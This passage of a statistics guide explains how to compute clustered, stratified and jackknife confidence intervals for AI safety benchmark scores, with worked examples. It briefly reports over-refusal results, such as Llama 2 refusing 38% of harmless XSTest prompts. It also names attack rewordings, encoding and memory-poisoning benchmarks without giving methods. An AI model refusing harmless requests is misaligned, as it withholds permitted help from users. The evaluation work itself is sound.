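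Suppose an evaluator draws 300 messages at random from a million that users have sent to a model. The ordinary standard error already reflects how much such a draw varies, even if the model refuses far more often in some languages than in others and scores within a language are therefore correlated. Clustering by language would make the interval too wide because the evaluator sampled individual messages rather than whole languages.

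Abadie, Athey and colleagues demonstrated this in an earlier version of the paper (2017) with a simulated population of ten million people in 100 groups. A treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of the groups and lowered it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect was zero. They drew a random 1% of the people 10,000 times. Ordinary 95% intervals contained zero in 95.0% of the samples, while clustered intervals were several times as wide and contained zero in nearly all of them. The paper describes the two standard errors as correct "but for different estimands", meaning that they measure uncertainty about different quantities. The clustered standard error would have been right if the 100 groups had been drawn at random from 1,000 groups. The sample would look the same in either case, so the researcher needs to know how it was drawn.

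Evaluators comparing two safety methods rarely assign them by group, because they usually give every prompt to both. Group assignment can happen when people attack the model by hand. If 20 testers attack method A and 20 others attack method B, and each writes 15 prompts, the evaluator has assigned methods to testers rather than to individual prompts. The tester is then the cluster, even if the claim is only about these 40 people.

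The older advice in economics was to be cautious and cluster by the largest groups available, as long as enough of them remained. Abadie and colleagues show that this can make standard errors much too large. They used census data on 2.6 million Americans to estimate the effect of college attendance on earnings. The ordinary standard error was 0.0012, and clustering by state raised it to 0.0269. The data covered every state, so there were no unseen states to allow for. Their own method takes this into account and gave 0.0035.

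The usual clustered standard error is too large only when the sample includes a substantial share of all the groups. This is not a problem for source requests, because 60 requests are a tiny share of the harmful requests that someone could write.

### Fixed categories as strata

Another invented benchmark has 300 unrelated harmful requests, 30 in each of ten harm categories. A model gives 12 harmful answers in each of two categories, one in each of six others and none in the last two. Its harmful-response rate is 30 out of 300, or 10%.

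The variance of a single score, 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, splits into two parts:

0.09 = 0.067 (average variance within categories) + 0.023 (variance between category rates)

If every version of the benchmark has 30 requests from each of the same ten categories, differences between categories cannot make the overall rate vary from one version to the next. Only the variance within categories, 0.067, contributes to the standard error, which is √(0.067/300), or 1.5 percentage points. Ignoring the categories gives 1.7 points. Stratifying therefore narrows the interval as much as adding about 100 requests would.

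Clustering by category treats the ten category rates as draws from a larger collection of categories. The rates have a standard deviation of 15.9 points, and dividing by √10 gives a standard error of 5.0 points.

| Treatment of the ten categories | Standard error | What a new version would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Strata | 1.5 points | New requests in the same ten categories |
| Ignored | 1.7 points | New requests, with category shares left to chance |
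| Clusters | 5.0 points | New requests in ten new categories |

If the categories come from a policy the model has to follow, the evaluator wants the first row. The third row suits someone who wants to predict how the model handles kinds of harm the benchmark leaves out, and who is willing to assume that those kinds resemble the ten included categories.

Suppose, as a middle case, that the policy lists 20 categories and the authors picked ten at random. Abadie and colleagues show that when a sample includes a share q of all groups, the right variance is q times the variance for a complete set of groups plus 1 − q times the clustered variance. Here q = 0.5, so the standard error is √(0.5 × 1.5² + 0.5 × 5.0²), or 3.7 points.

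Stratifying helps only when rates differ between categories, and it requires the category shares to match the population of interest. If fraud makes up 10% of the benchmark but 40% of the requests in that population, the evaluator should first weight the category rates by their population shares.

Topics can also be treated as either clusters or strata. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested whether politically loaded wording shifts the views that ten language models express on ten contested topics, such as gun control. All 40 comparisons were statistically significant when they paired opposing versions of the questions, and 38 remained significant when they clustered by topic. Clustering by topic fits their conclusions, which are about political topics in general, although they chose the topics rather than sampling them. If the conclusions were only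 about these ten topics, the topics would be strata.

### How some published benchmarks are built

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests over-refusal with 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, 25 for each of ten types of resemblance. It also has 200 harmful prompts, made by changing as few words of the harmless ones as possible, for example by turning a question about killing a Python process into one about killing a person. In six of the types, each harmful prompt matches one harmless prompt. In the other four, which concern discrimination and privacy, each harmful prompt matches two. The 450 prompts therefore form 200 groups, of which 150 are pairs and 50 are sets of three.

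The group is the right unit for any result that combines the harmless and harmful prompts, such as how well a model tells them apart. For the over-refusal rate alone, an evaluator can defend using the 250 individual prompts, because the prompts within each type were written to vary in vocabulary and sentence structure. A more cautious evaluator would group any two harmless prompts that share a harmful counterpart, which again leaves 200 groups.

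The ten types are strata, and how they are treated affects the standard error. Llama 2, a 2023 Meta model, fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts with its original system prompt. The rate was 96% for questions that are safe because of their context, such as a video game, but 12% for figures of speech. The standard error of the 38% figure, calculated from the published rates, is 2.7 points with types as strata, 3.1 points if types are ignored and 8.1 points with types as clusters.

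Even the stratified interval applies only to this list of prompt types. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250 harmless prompts, and 13 of those 16 asked for private details about fictional characters. Without that type, its over-refusal rate would have been 1.3% instead of 6.4%.

*SORRY-Bench* (2024) measures how often models comply with unsafe instructions in 44 categories of risk. It has 440 base instructions and 20 ways of rewording each one. *MAGIC* (2026), a paper on training models against automated attacks, lists six that change the style of writing, five that add persuasion, four that encode the text, for instance in Morse code, and five that translate it. With the base versions, this makes 9,240 prompts but only 440 independent groups. The base instruction is therefore the defensible unit for clustering, with the 44 categories as strata.

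The difference is largest for a clean result. If a model complied with none of the 9,240 prompts, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.03% on its compliance rate, assuming the prompts were independent. If all 21 versions of an instruction always drew the same kind of answer, there would be only 440 separate trials, and the limit would be 0.7%. Kaur states that the bounds on what a clean benchmark can prove apply only to approximately independent trials.

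Contamination can also affect a whole group of prompts. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a paper on training models to refuse in a psychologically informed way, found 37 of the 440 base instructions in its own training data and used the remaining 403 as its base test set. A model trained on an instruction may also have an advantage on its 20 reworded versions, so an evaluator should remove those as well.

*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether attackers can corrupt the long-term memory of AI agents. A language model generated 300 families of scenarios, of which 235 were kept and turned into 1,016 cases covering five kinds of attack. The multiple-choice version has 994 cases and 1,342 questions. Because several questions can come from one case, *MemForm* calculates confidence intervals by resampling cases rather than questions.

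This works well for each kind of attack separately. For attacks that write directly to memory, for example, the 235 families produced 235 cases. The average over all five kinds needs different treatment because it combines cases from the same families. For GLM-5.2, the average success rate was 71.7%, with an interval of 68.8% to 74.3%. Combining the five separate intervals as if they were independent gives almost exactly that width, so the published interval seems not to account for shared families. If outcomes from the same family had a correlation of 0.2, the interval should be up to a third wider. Resampling the 235 families would correct this.

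### When every request meets every template

In the running example, every source request appears in every template. SORRY-Bench has the same structure, which statisticians call a crossed design. Each prompt therefore belongs to two groups, the prompts that share its request and the prompts that share its template.

Suppose there are R requests and T templates. Write V_R for the variance between requests, V_T for the variance between templates, and V_RT for what remains, which includes cases where a particular request works unusually well in a particular template. If a new version would have both new requests and new templates, the variance of the overall rate is

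V_R/R + V_T/T + V_RT/(RT)

The template term, V_T/T, drops out when a claim is about new requests in the same templates, and the request term, V_R/R, drops out when it is about the same requests in new templates. Adding requests never reduces V_T/T, so a benchmark with thousands of requests and five templates can still give a poor estimate of how a model responds to other templates.

Suppose method A's 30 harmful answers split into 9, 7, 5, 5 and 4 across the five templates of 60 prompts each. The template rates run from 6.7% to 15%. Dividing their standard deviation by √5 gives a standard error of 1.5 points for the same requests in new templates. With only five templates, the 95% multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the margin is about 4 points either way. Even that margin assumes the five templates resemble the ones attackers will use next.

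In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) asked four models to answer claims with rhetorical fallacies, such as an attack on the person making the claim. The benchmark combines 80 claims with 15 templates, which fall into seven framings. Some framings state a plain request, some mention a political campaign, and others present the task as coaching for student debaters. Each model responded to each combination five times, which produced 23,990 valid responses in total. Kanke calculated the confidence intervals by resampling the 80 claims, keeping all responses to a claim together.

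Those intervals are appropriate for new claims in the same 15 templates. Averaged over models and templates, refusal rates for individual claims ranged only from 19.3% to 30.3%. With 80 claims whose rates are that close, the standard error of the overall rate, 25.1%, cannot exceed 0.6 points. The framings had a much larger effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused every request in the political framing and none in the coaching one. If we treat the seven framings as draws from a larger set and use their average rates, the standard error of the same overall rate is about 7 points. Kanke chose the framings to be different from one another, so this figure is only a rough guide, but it shows that we can learn little about other framings from the overall rate.

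Resampling claims is still the right choice for Kanke's main finding, that changing the framing changes how often models refuse. This finding compares named framings that would all appear in a new version, and every claim appears in each framing. A statement such as "GPT-5.5 refuses 52.8% of these requests" is less robust, because a different mix of framings could have produced almost any rate.

The purpose of the evaluation therefore determines which groups to treat as new:

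| Claim | New in the next version | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| The model resists these known attack templates | Requests | Request |
| The model refuses this fixed list of requests however people word them | Templates | Template |
| The model refuses harmful requests in general | Requests and templates | Both |

Most safety papers make claims that extend beyond the templates they tested, with enough requests but too few templates to support them. In that case, it is better to limit the claim to the tested templates and publish the rate for each one.

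Some designs cross only fixed categories. GYROval, a test of the cultural values that models express, combines seven themes, four roles and eight aspects of values into 224 cells, with one short scenario written for each. A new version would keep all the categories but use new scenarios, so the scenario is the unit. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion partly from the rule on sampling and assignment, and they note that counting each model's 30 runs per scenario as separate evidence would make the standard error about 5.5 times too small.

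### Signs of undeclared clusters

Benchmark files often lack the columns needed to trace prompts to their origin. The most direct check is to search for near-duplicates. A common measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a person?" share five of their eight distinct words, for a similarity of 0.63.

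In their 225-row file, Didenko and colleagues found one pair of identical scenarios, left over from merging two tables. No other pair had a similarity above 0.5. Pan and colleagues used the measure while building their benchmark and rejected any new scenario family whose summary had a similarity above 0.72 to that of an earlier family. The families they kept form 27,495 pairs, with an average similarity of 0.11 and a maximum of 0.58.

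Related prompts can have a low similarity score. A translated or encoded prompt may share no words with its original, so a search for similar words would miss many of the groups in SORRY-Bench. Unrelated requests can also look almost identical if they share a long template. Evaluators should therefore translate and decode prompts and remove the template text before comparing them.

Generated prompts need particular care, because a language model can put the same idea in new words. GYROval started with 91 expert-approved scenarios and used them as seeds to generate the rest. Two scenarios from one seed could present the same dilemma with few words in common. If a second version of the benchmark would start from new seeds, the scenarios from each seed may form a cluster, and the published dataset should list the seed for each scenario.

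Several other clues are easy to check:

- The number of prompts is a multiple of a smaller number mentioned in the paper, as when 60 requests become 300 prompts.
- Prompt identifiers share a stem, such as "fraud_12_a" and "fraud_12_b".
- Neighbouring rows name the same person, product or chemical.
- The authors merged several public collections, which may have copied from one another.
- Harmful answers occur in runs of equal length when the file is in its original order.

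The last and weakest clue is a pattern in the scores, where harmful answers occur together in the file. This could also happen because the file is sorted by harm category, which would suggest strata rather than clusters. An evaluator who sees this pattern should find out how the authors wrote the prompts. If they cannot say, the evaluator can group prompts that appear to share a request and report the interval both with and without that grouping.

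## Computing a clustered standard error

The clustered standard error treats each source request as a separate draw, whereas the usual standard error treats each prompt as one. Once the evaluator has grouped the prompts into clusters, they need only the number of harmful answers in each cluster to calculate the clustered standard error.

### Adding residuals within each cluster

The measured rate p̂ differs from the true rate p by the average deviation of the scores from p. If U_c is the sum of the deviations in cluster c, then

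p̂ − p = (1/n) Σ U_c

The clusters are independent, so the variances of these sums add up. Each sum averages zero over repetitions of the benchmark, which makes its square an estimate of its variance. One squared sum is a poor estimate, but the total over many clusters is much better. Since p is unknown, the evaluator measures deviations from p̂ instead. These are the residuals, and u_c is their sum in cluster c:

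clustered standard error = (1/n) √(Σ u_c²)

The naive formula differs from the clustered one only in that it squares each residual before adding. A source request with five harmful answers under method A has five residuals of 0.9. They contribute 4.05 to the naive sum and 20.25 to the clustered sum, because the clustered formula adds them to get 4.5 before squaring.

The table applies the clustered formula to method A, where each cluster of five prompts has an expected 0.5 harmful answers.

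| Number of source requests | Harmful answers per request | Residual sum | Squared | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 81.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 12.5 |

The contributions add up to 103, so the clustered standard error is √103/300, or 3.38 percentage points, compared with a naive standard error of 1.73 points. The 95% interval therefore widens from about ±3.4 to ±6.6 points, and runs from 3.4% to 16.6%.

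Miller rewrites this formula as the naive variance plus the products of residuals for every pair of prompts in the same cluster. In the running example, individual prompts contribute 27 of the 103 and pairs contribute 76. If scores within a cluster were unrelated, the products would average about zero, and the clustered and naive standard errors would be about the same. If all the scores within a cluster were identical, each cluster would count as one observation.

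Method B's harmful answers are more spread out, with no more than two for any request. Its squared sums total 24.6, which gives a clustered standard error of 1.65 points, compared with a naive standard error of 1.37. The correction can therefore be large for one method and small for another on the same prompts.

### The design effect and the effective sample size

The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of a score. For method A it is 103/27, or 3.8. Clustering multiplies the width of an interval by the square root of the design effect, which is 1.95 here.

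Suppose every cluster has m prompts, every score has variance σ², and any two scores in a cluster have correlation ρ, the intra-cluster correlation. The variance of a cluster's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the prompts were independent, the variance would be mσ², so the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The statistician Leslie Kish introduced the design effect for survey samples in 1965. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models that classify texts, where several texts may have the same writer. When cluster sizes differ, the paper follows Kish in using the average size for m as a reasonable approximation.

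For method A, 1 + 4ρ = 3.8, so ρ is about 0.7. If a request gets a harmful answer in one template, it will probably get one in the others too. For method B, ρ is only about 0.11.

Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would estimate the rate equally well. Method A's 300 prompts are equivalent to about 79 independent ones, and method B's to about 206.

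| Prompts per cluster | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 25 | 3.4 | 8.2 | 17.8 | 25 |

Even a weak correlation matters when clusters are large. Kaur gives the example of a safety benchmark with ρ = 0.1 and 25 prompts per cluster, where the effective sample size is only 29% of the nominal one.

The design effect is most useful before a benchmark exists, or when only summary figures are available. An evaluator who has the individual scores can calculate the clustered standard error directly, without assuming equal cluster sizes or a single correlation.

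### How large the correction is on real benchmarks

Miller compared clustered and naive standard errors on three tests of ability, using results from Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM presents each school mathematics problem in ten languages. The last two columns below follow from the published ratios and average cluster sizes.

| Test | Average questions per cluster | Clustered error ÷ naive error | Design effect | Implied ρ |
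|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 16.4 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 10 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3.3 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 0.09 |

DROP has the largest ratio because it has both the largest clusters and the highest correlation. The ratio would fall to about 1.5 if DROP had either RACE-H's correlation or as few questions per passage as RACE-H. The implied correlation for DROP is probably somewhat too high, because passages with many questions affect the variance more than the average size suggests. Miller concludes that Meta's Llama 3 report, which ignored clustering, probably gives intervals that are too narrow for reading tests.

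Benchmarks that generate questions from templates can have much larger design effects. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests whether language models recommend the right maintenance for industrial equipment, with about 45 questions generated from each diagnostic rule. Across 30 models, ρ averaged 0.90 and the design effect was about 40, so the benchmark was equivalent to about 130 independent questions. Accounting for clustering increased the margin of error for a model with 75% accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 points. Safety benchmarks that include dozens of rewordings of each request could have the same problem.

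Evaluators can overestimate ρ if they pool groups with different average rates. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, compared prompts in different languages, with each prompt belonging to only one of the languages compared. For one comparison, the design effect was 3.83 when calculated within each language and 5.35 across both, because pooling counted the difference between the languages as clustering. An evaluator who treats harm categories as strata should likewise measure residuals from each category's rate.

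### When there are few clusters

*A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2015) recommends clustered standard errors when the number of clusters is large. With few clusters, the formula tends to underestimate the standard error. The evaluator measures residuals from p̂, which is calculated from the same clusters, so the residual sums are on average closer to zero than the sums of deviations from the true mean. With G clusters of equal size, the estimated variance averages (G − 1)/G times the true variance, so multiplying it by G/(G − 1) removes the bias.

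The standard error is also uncertain, since it comes from only G squared sums. The usual remedy is to replace 1.96 with the multiplier from Student's t-distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. The table shows the effect of both corrections. Its last column assumes clusters of equal size whose rates follow a normal distribution.

| Clusters | Correction to standard error | t multiplier | Total widening | Coverage without corrections |
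|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | × 1.118 | 2.78 | 58% | 85% |
| 10 | × 1.054 | 2.26 | 22% | 90% |
| 20 | × 1.026 | 2.09 | 10% | 93% |
| 60 | × 1.008 | 2.00 | 3% | 94% |

For method A, the corrections raise the standard error from 3.38 to 3.41 points and the margin from 6.6 to 6.8. Miller's formula includes neither correction. Omitting them makes little difference with the hundreds of passages in DROP, but it would matter for a benchmark built from ten seed scenarios.

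Real data usually depart from the table's assumptions. Didenko and colleagues, drawing on Cameron and Miller, give about 50 clusters as the usual minimum. They report that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. However, no single threshold is safe. In *Cluster-Robust Inference*, their 2022 slides for a later survey, Cameron and Miller warn that the "few clusters" problem can also occur with many clusters.

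Method A has 60 clusters, but four of them contribute 81 of the 103 in the sum of squares. If the benchmark had included only two such requests, with two safe ones replacing the others, the measured rate would have been 6.7% and the clustered standard error 2.6 points. A lucky draw therefore lowers both the rate and its apparent uncertainty. The Wald interval has the same fault when prompts are independent.

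Unequal cluster sizes cause a similar problem. *Pitfalls when Estimating Treatment Effects Using Clustered Data* notes that standard errors tend to be too small when cluster sizes vary a lot. Suppose 300 prompts come from 21 requests, one with 100 prompts and twenty with 10 each. The large cluster has 20 harmful answers, five of the small ones have 2 each, and the rest have none. The overall rate is again 10%, and the clustered formula gives 3.7 points with or without the G/(G − 1) correction. But the large cluster pulls the overall rate towards its own rate of 20%, which makes that cluster's residuals misleadingly small.

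The cluster jackknife avoids this by leaving out one cluster at a time and recalculating the rate. Writing p̂₍₋c₎ for the rate without cluster c, the variance is

[(G − 1)/G] × Σ (p̂₍₋c₎ − p̂)²

Leaving out the large cluster lowers the rate from 10% to 5%, while leaving out any small cluster changes it by only about a third of a point. The jackknife standard error is 5.1 points, compared with 3.7 from the clustered formula. With clusters of equal size, the jackknife reduces to the ordinary formula with the G/(G − 1) correction, as does another common refinement, the bias-reduced estimator that software often labels CR2. Method A's standard error therefore stays at 3.41 points under both.

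*Jackknife Standard Errors for Clustered Regression* (Hansen, 2025) proves that a jackknife variance estimate is never biased downwards, whereas intervals from conventional standard errors have zero coverage in the worst case. Typical benchmarks are far from that worst case, but the jackknife requires no model responses beyond those already collected. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) shows how to compute it efficiently even for very large samples. An evaluator estimating a single rate from unequal clusters can use the jackknife by default.

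Economists often use the wild cluster bootstrap when they have few clusters. To test whether the true rate could be 5%, the evaluator measures residuals from 5%, then flips the sign of every residual in about half the clusters, chosen at random, and recalculates the test statistic. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large the statistic tends to be when the true rate is 5%. The 95% interval contains every rate that this test does not reject.

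The wild bootstrap usually works better than a t-test, but *Pitfalls when Estimating Treatment Effects Using Clustered Data* warns that it can mislead badly, particularly when very few clusters received the treatment. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) adds that the classic version performs worse with few clusters. The method is also better suited to scores near the middle of the scale than to rates near zero. Flipping signs treats positive and negative deviations as equally likely, but a request can exceed a 5% rate by far more than it can fall below it.

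### Resampling whole clusters

The cluster bootstrap works like the ordinary bootstrap, except that the evaluator resamples 60 source requests, each with all five of its scores, instead of 300 separate scores. For method A, the interval runs from about 4% to 17%.

This interval is slightly lopsided, as it should be for a rate near zero. Otherwise the bootstrap has the same weaknesses as the formula. When clusters are equal in size, the spread of the resampled rates is exactly the uncorrected standard error, 3.38 points, so the bootstrap is also too optimistic with few clusters. Its advantage is that it works for statistics with no simple standard error formula, such as a median or a weighted combination of several rates. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a free Python library with a function that resamples whole clusters.

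The choice between resampling prompts and resampling clusters matters for published safety scores. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu et al., 2026) trains language models to resist attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation. It uses a bootstrap that resamples harmful behaviours for the average over five test sets, but for each separate test set it uses Wilson intervals, which assume that all dialogues are independent. One set has 516 dialogues, made by applying five kinds of attack to roughly 100 behaviours, so its structure is almost the same as in the running example. If the correlation between results for dialogues about the same behaviour were 0.2, the correct intervals for this set would be about a third wider than the reported ones.

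### Clustering by request and by template

In the running example, a claim about new requests in new templates needs a standard error that allows for both. Two-way clustering, which Cameron and Miller's guide also covers, combines three variance estimates:

variance clustered by request + variance clustered by template − variance without clustering

The subtraction is needed because both clustered estimates include each prompt's own variance. Method A's template counts are 9, 7, 5, 5 and 4, compared with an expected 6 each, so the squared residual sums total 16. The two-way standard error is therefore √(103 + 16 − 27)/300, or 3.20 points.

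This is smaller than the 3.38 points from clustering by request alone, though it should not be, because it is meant to account for more kinds of variation. The cause is the small number of templates. Every template contains the same 60 requests, so differences between requests do not make the template totals differ, but the third term still subtracts some of that variation. With many templates, the amount wrongly subtracted would be negligible.

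For a fully crossed benchmark, it is safer to estimate the variance components from the previous section and add them up. An analysis of variance for method A gives V_R = 0.0646 between requests, V_T = 0.0007 between templates, and V_RT = 0.0260 for the remainder. Then

V_R/60 + V_T/5 + V_RT/300 = 0.0013

and the standard error is 3.6 points. Nearly all of it comes from the requests, although five templates are too few to estimate V_T with any confidence.

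### Rates near zero

The clustered standard error corrects the width of the Wald interval but leaves it centred on the measured rate. For method A, an easy improvement is to use the effective sample size of 79 instead of 300 in the Wilson formula. This gives an interval of 5.1% to 18.6%, compared with 3.4% to 16.6% for the clustered Wald interval. Calculating the interval on the log-odds scale, which keeps its limits above zero, gives almost the same result, 5.1% to 18.8%.

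Kaur objects to using an effective sample size in the exact interval, which requires a whole number of independent trials. The Wilson formula needs only a variance, so it works with a fractional sample size, but the result is still approximate.

The approximation becomes less accurate as harmful answers become rarer. Suppose a stricter method gives 3 harmful answers in 300. If they come from three different requests, the clustered standard error is 0.56 points, about the same as the naive one. If all three come from the same request, the estimate of ρ depends on that single request, the clustered standard error is 0.99 points, and the adjusted Wilson interval runs from 0.2% to 5.4% instead of 0.3% to 2.9%.

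When no answer is harmful, every residual is zero and so is the clustered standard error. The data also contain no information about ρ, so the effective sample size can't be estimated. The evaluator can still calculate a one-sided 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful answers, p, for the two extreme cases. If all 300 prompts are independent, the limit is 1.0%. If the five prompts from a request always get the same kind of answer, the benchmark is equivalent to 60 independent trials, and solving (1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05 gives a limit of 4.9%.

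The 4.9% limit holds for any correlation within requests, as long as the requests are independent of each other. If all five answers to a request are harmless, then the answer to a prompt picked at random from the five is also harmless, so the chance that all five are harmless is at most 1 − p. An evaluator who needs a guarantee can therefore count requests instead of prompts and use the exact method.

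### The beta-binomial model

To get a limit between 1.0% and 4.9%, the evaluator has to assume something about how harmful answers bunch together. The beta-binomial model assumes that each source request has its own rate, θ_c, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p. Given that rate, the answers to the request's prompts are independent. A second number, d, controls how much the requests differ:

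θ_c ~ Beta(dp, d(1 − p))

ρ = 1/(1 + d)

When d is large, all requests have nearly the same rate and the prompts are almost independent. When d is close to zero, most requests have a rate near 0% or 100%. Method A's correlation of 0.7 corresponds to a d of about 0.43.

Under this model, the chance that all m prompts from one request get harmless answers is

P(no harmful answers) = [d(1 − p)/d] × [(d(1 − p) + 1)/(d + 1)] × … × [(d(1 − p) + m − 1)/(d + m − 1)]

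Each factor is the probability that the next answer is harmless, given that the earlier ones were. These probabilities rise because each harmless answer makes it more likely that the request is a safe one. The product raised to the power of 60 is the probability of a clean run on the whole benchmark, and the upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. The table compares these limits with those from putting the effective sample size into the exact formula for a clean run.

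| Assumed ρ | Beta-binomial upper limit | Limit from effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| 0.7 | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 4.9% | 4.9% |

Both columns rise with ρ because clustering makes a run with no harmful answers more likely at any given harm rate. When a few requests account for most of the harmful answers, a benchmark can easily include none of those requests. Kaur makes the same point and recommends the beta-binomial model over the effective sample size, which is only a rough substitute. In this table, the effective sample size gives the more cautious figures.

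The limit depends on the pattern of harm as well as on ρ. At ρ = 0.7, it is 2.3% if 70% of requests get the same kind of answer in every template and the rest behave like independent prompts. It is 3.5% if most requests never draw harmful answers and a few draw them about 70% of the time. The beta-binomial model gives 2.9%. A clean run cannot show which pattern is right.

### Testing the Bayesian version

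Bowyer and colleagues build a Bayesian interval from the beta-binomial model. They give p a uniform prior and d a gamma prior with shape and scale 1. Their program draws 10,000 pairs of p and d from these priors and weights each pair by the probability it assigns to the observed counts. It then resamples the values of p in proportion to the weights and takes the middle 95% as the interval. This runs in a fraction of a second.

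For method A, this model gives an interval of about 6% to 19%, close to the adjusted Wilson interval. With a clean run of 300 prompts, only about 1 in 100 random draws carries much weight, so the evaluator should use far more than 10,000 draws.

Bowyer and colleagues tested the method by repeating their simulation of small benchmarks with the questions grouped in clusters. They drew the overall success rates and the values of d from the same distributions that the Bayesian model uses as priors. They compared the model with Wald and bootstrap intervals, both with and without adjustment for clustering, and with Wilson, exact and Bayesian intervals that did not adjust for it. Only the Bayesian clustered model had the right coverage at every size, and the Wald interval still had the wrong coverage on small benchmarks when it used the clustered standard error.

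The comparison favored the Bayesian model, because a Bayesian interval has exactly the right average coverage when the data come from its own model and priors. Bowyer and colleagues checked for this with the same alternative success rates they tried for independent questions, and the Bayesian clustered intervals stayed close to their stated coverage. The model treats successes and failures symmetrically, so the test at a fixed success rate of 95% is also informative about a harmful-response rate of 5%.

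However, all of these checks kept the beta-binomial form and the gamma distribution for d. That distribution strongly favours high correlations. It gives a 63% chance that ρ exceeds 0.5 and only about a 1 in 8,000 chance that it is below 0.1, although Miller's figures for RACE-H imply a correlation of about 0.09. The simulations therefore show that the model can handle unexpected success rates, but they do not test it on weaker clustering than the gamma distribution favours or on a different pattern of harm.

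Bowyer and colleagues could also have compared their Bayesian model with stronger alternatives. They used the clustered standard error without the G/(G − 1) correction, and wrote that they knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method designed for such clustered data. A Wilson interval with an effective sample size is one candidate, and would be a fairer comparison than the clustered Wald interval. Their result is good evidence against using the clustered Wald interval on a benchmark of 100 questions or fewer, but weaker evidence that a Bayesian model is necessary.

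The data largely determine d when there are many clusters and a fair number of harmful answers, so the choice of prior matters little. When a run has no harmful answers, d depends almost entirely on the prior. For 0 harmful answers in the running example, the priors used by Bowyer and colleagues give a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 3%. A prior that favoured weak correlations would bring the limit close to 1% with the same data.

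An evaluator who has a run with no harmful answers can justify a value of ρ by estimating it from an earlier model that did give harmful answers to the same prompts. This estimate is still uncertain, because the correlation on one set of prompts was 0.7 for method A and 0.11 for method B. The report should therefore state the assumed correlation next to the limit, and also give the 4.9% limit that doesn't need this assumption.

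## Comparing two methods on the same prompts

In the running example, method A answers 30 of 300 prompts harmfully and method B answers 18, a gap of 4 percentage points. The standard error of that gap depends on whether the evaluator pairs the two methods' scores by prompt and whether they account for prompts that share a source request.

| Treatment | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
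| Unpaired, prompts independent | 2.21 points | −0.3 to 8.3 |
| Paired, prompts independent | 1.62 points | 0.8 to 7.2 |
| Unpaired, clustered by request | 3.77 points | −3.4 to 11.4 |
| Paired, clustered by request | 2.35 points | −0.6 to 8.6 |

The last row is the right one for a claim about new requests in the same five templates.

### Two separate rates

If A and B had answered different prompts, their errors would be unrelated and their variances would add up:

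unpaired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

For A and B this is √(1.73² + 1.37²), or 2.21 points. The interval includes zero, so an evaluator who stopped here would conclude that chance could explain B's better score. As Miller notes, the formula lets readers compare scores that two developers published separately, even if each developer used a different random subset of the benchmark. But it wastes information when one evaluator has both methods' answers to every prompt.

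### Pairing the scores

The paired difference for a prompt is A's score minus B's. It is 1 if only A gives a harmful answer, −1 if only B does, and 0 if they agree. Prompts with a difference of 1 or −1 are called discordant. In the example, 18 prompts have a difference of 1, 6 have −1 and 276 have 0. The average difference is 12/300, the same 4-point gap as before, but its standard error is smaller.

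Write a and b for the two scores on a prompt. The variance of their difference is

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)

The covariance is positive when the methods tend to fail on the same prompts. A benchmark that happens to include many dangerous prompts then raises both rates, and much of that rise cancels out in the difference. For 0/1 scores, the covariance is the share of prompts on which both methods fail, minus the product of their rates:

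Cov(a, b) = 0.04 − 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.034

The two variances are 0.0900 and 0.0564, so the variance of the difference is 0.1464 − 0.0680 = 0.0784. Dividing by 300 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.62 points. The interval now excludes zero. With different prompts for each method, the evaluator would have needed about 560 per method for the same precision.

There is a shorter route to the same variance. The squared difference is 1 on a discordant prompt and 0 on any other, so its average is the share of discordant prompts. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which gives

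Var(a − b) = discordant share − gap² = 0.08 − 0.04² = 0.0784

The two formulas agree. If w is the share of prompts on which both methods fail, the first formula simplifies to p_A + p_B − 2w − (p_A − p_B)². The first three terms equal the discordant share, because p_A + p_B counts every shared failure twice and subtracting 2w removes both counts.

If both methods' scores have the same variance, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a fraction equal to the correlation between the scores. Miller gives the reduction for a correlation of 0.5 as one third, but Miller's own formula gives one half. The scores of A and B have a correlation of 0.48 and slightly different variances, and pairing reduces the variance of their difference by 46%.

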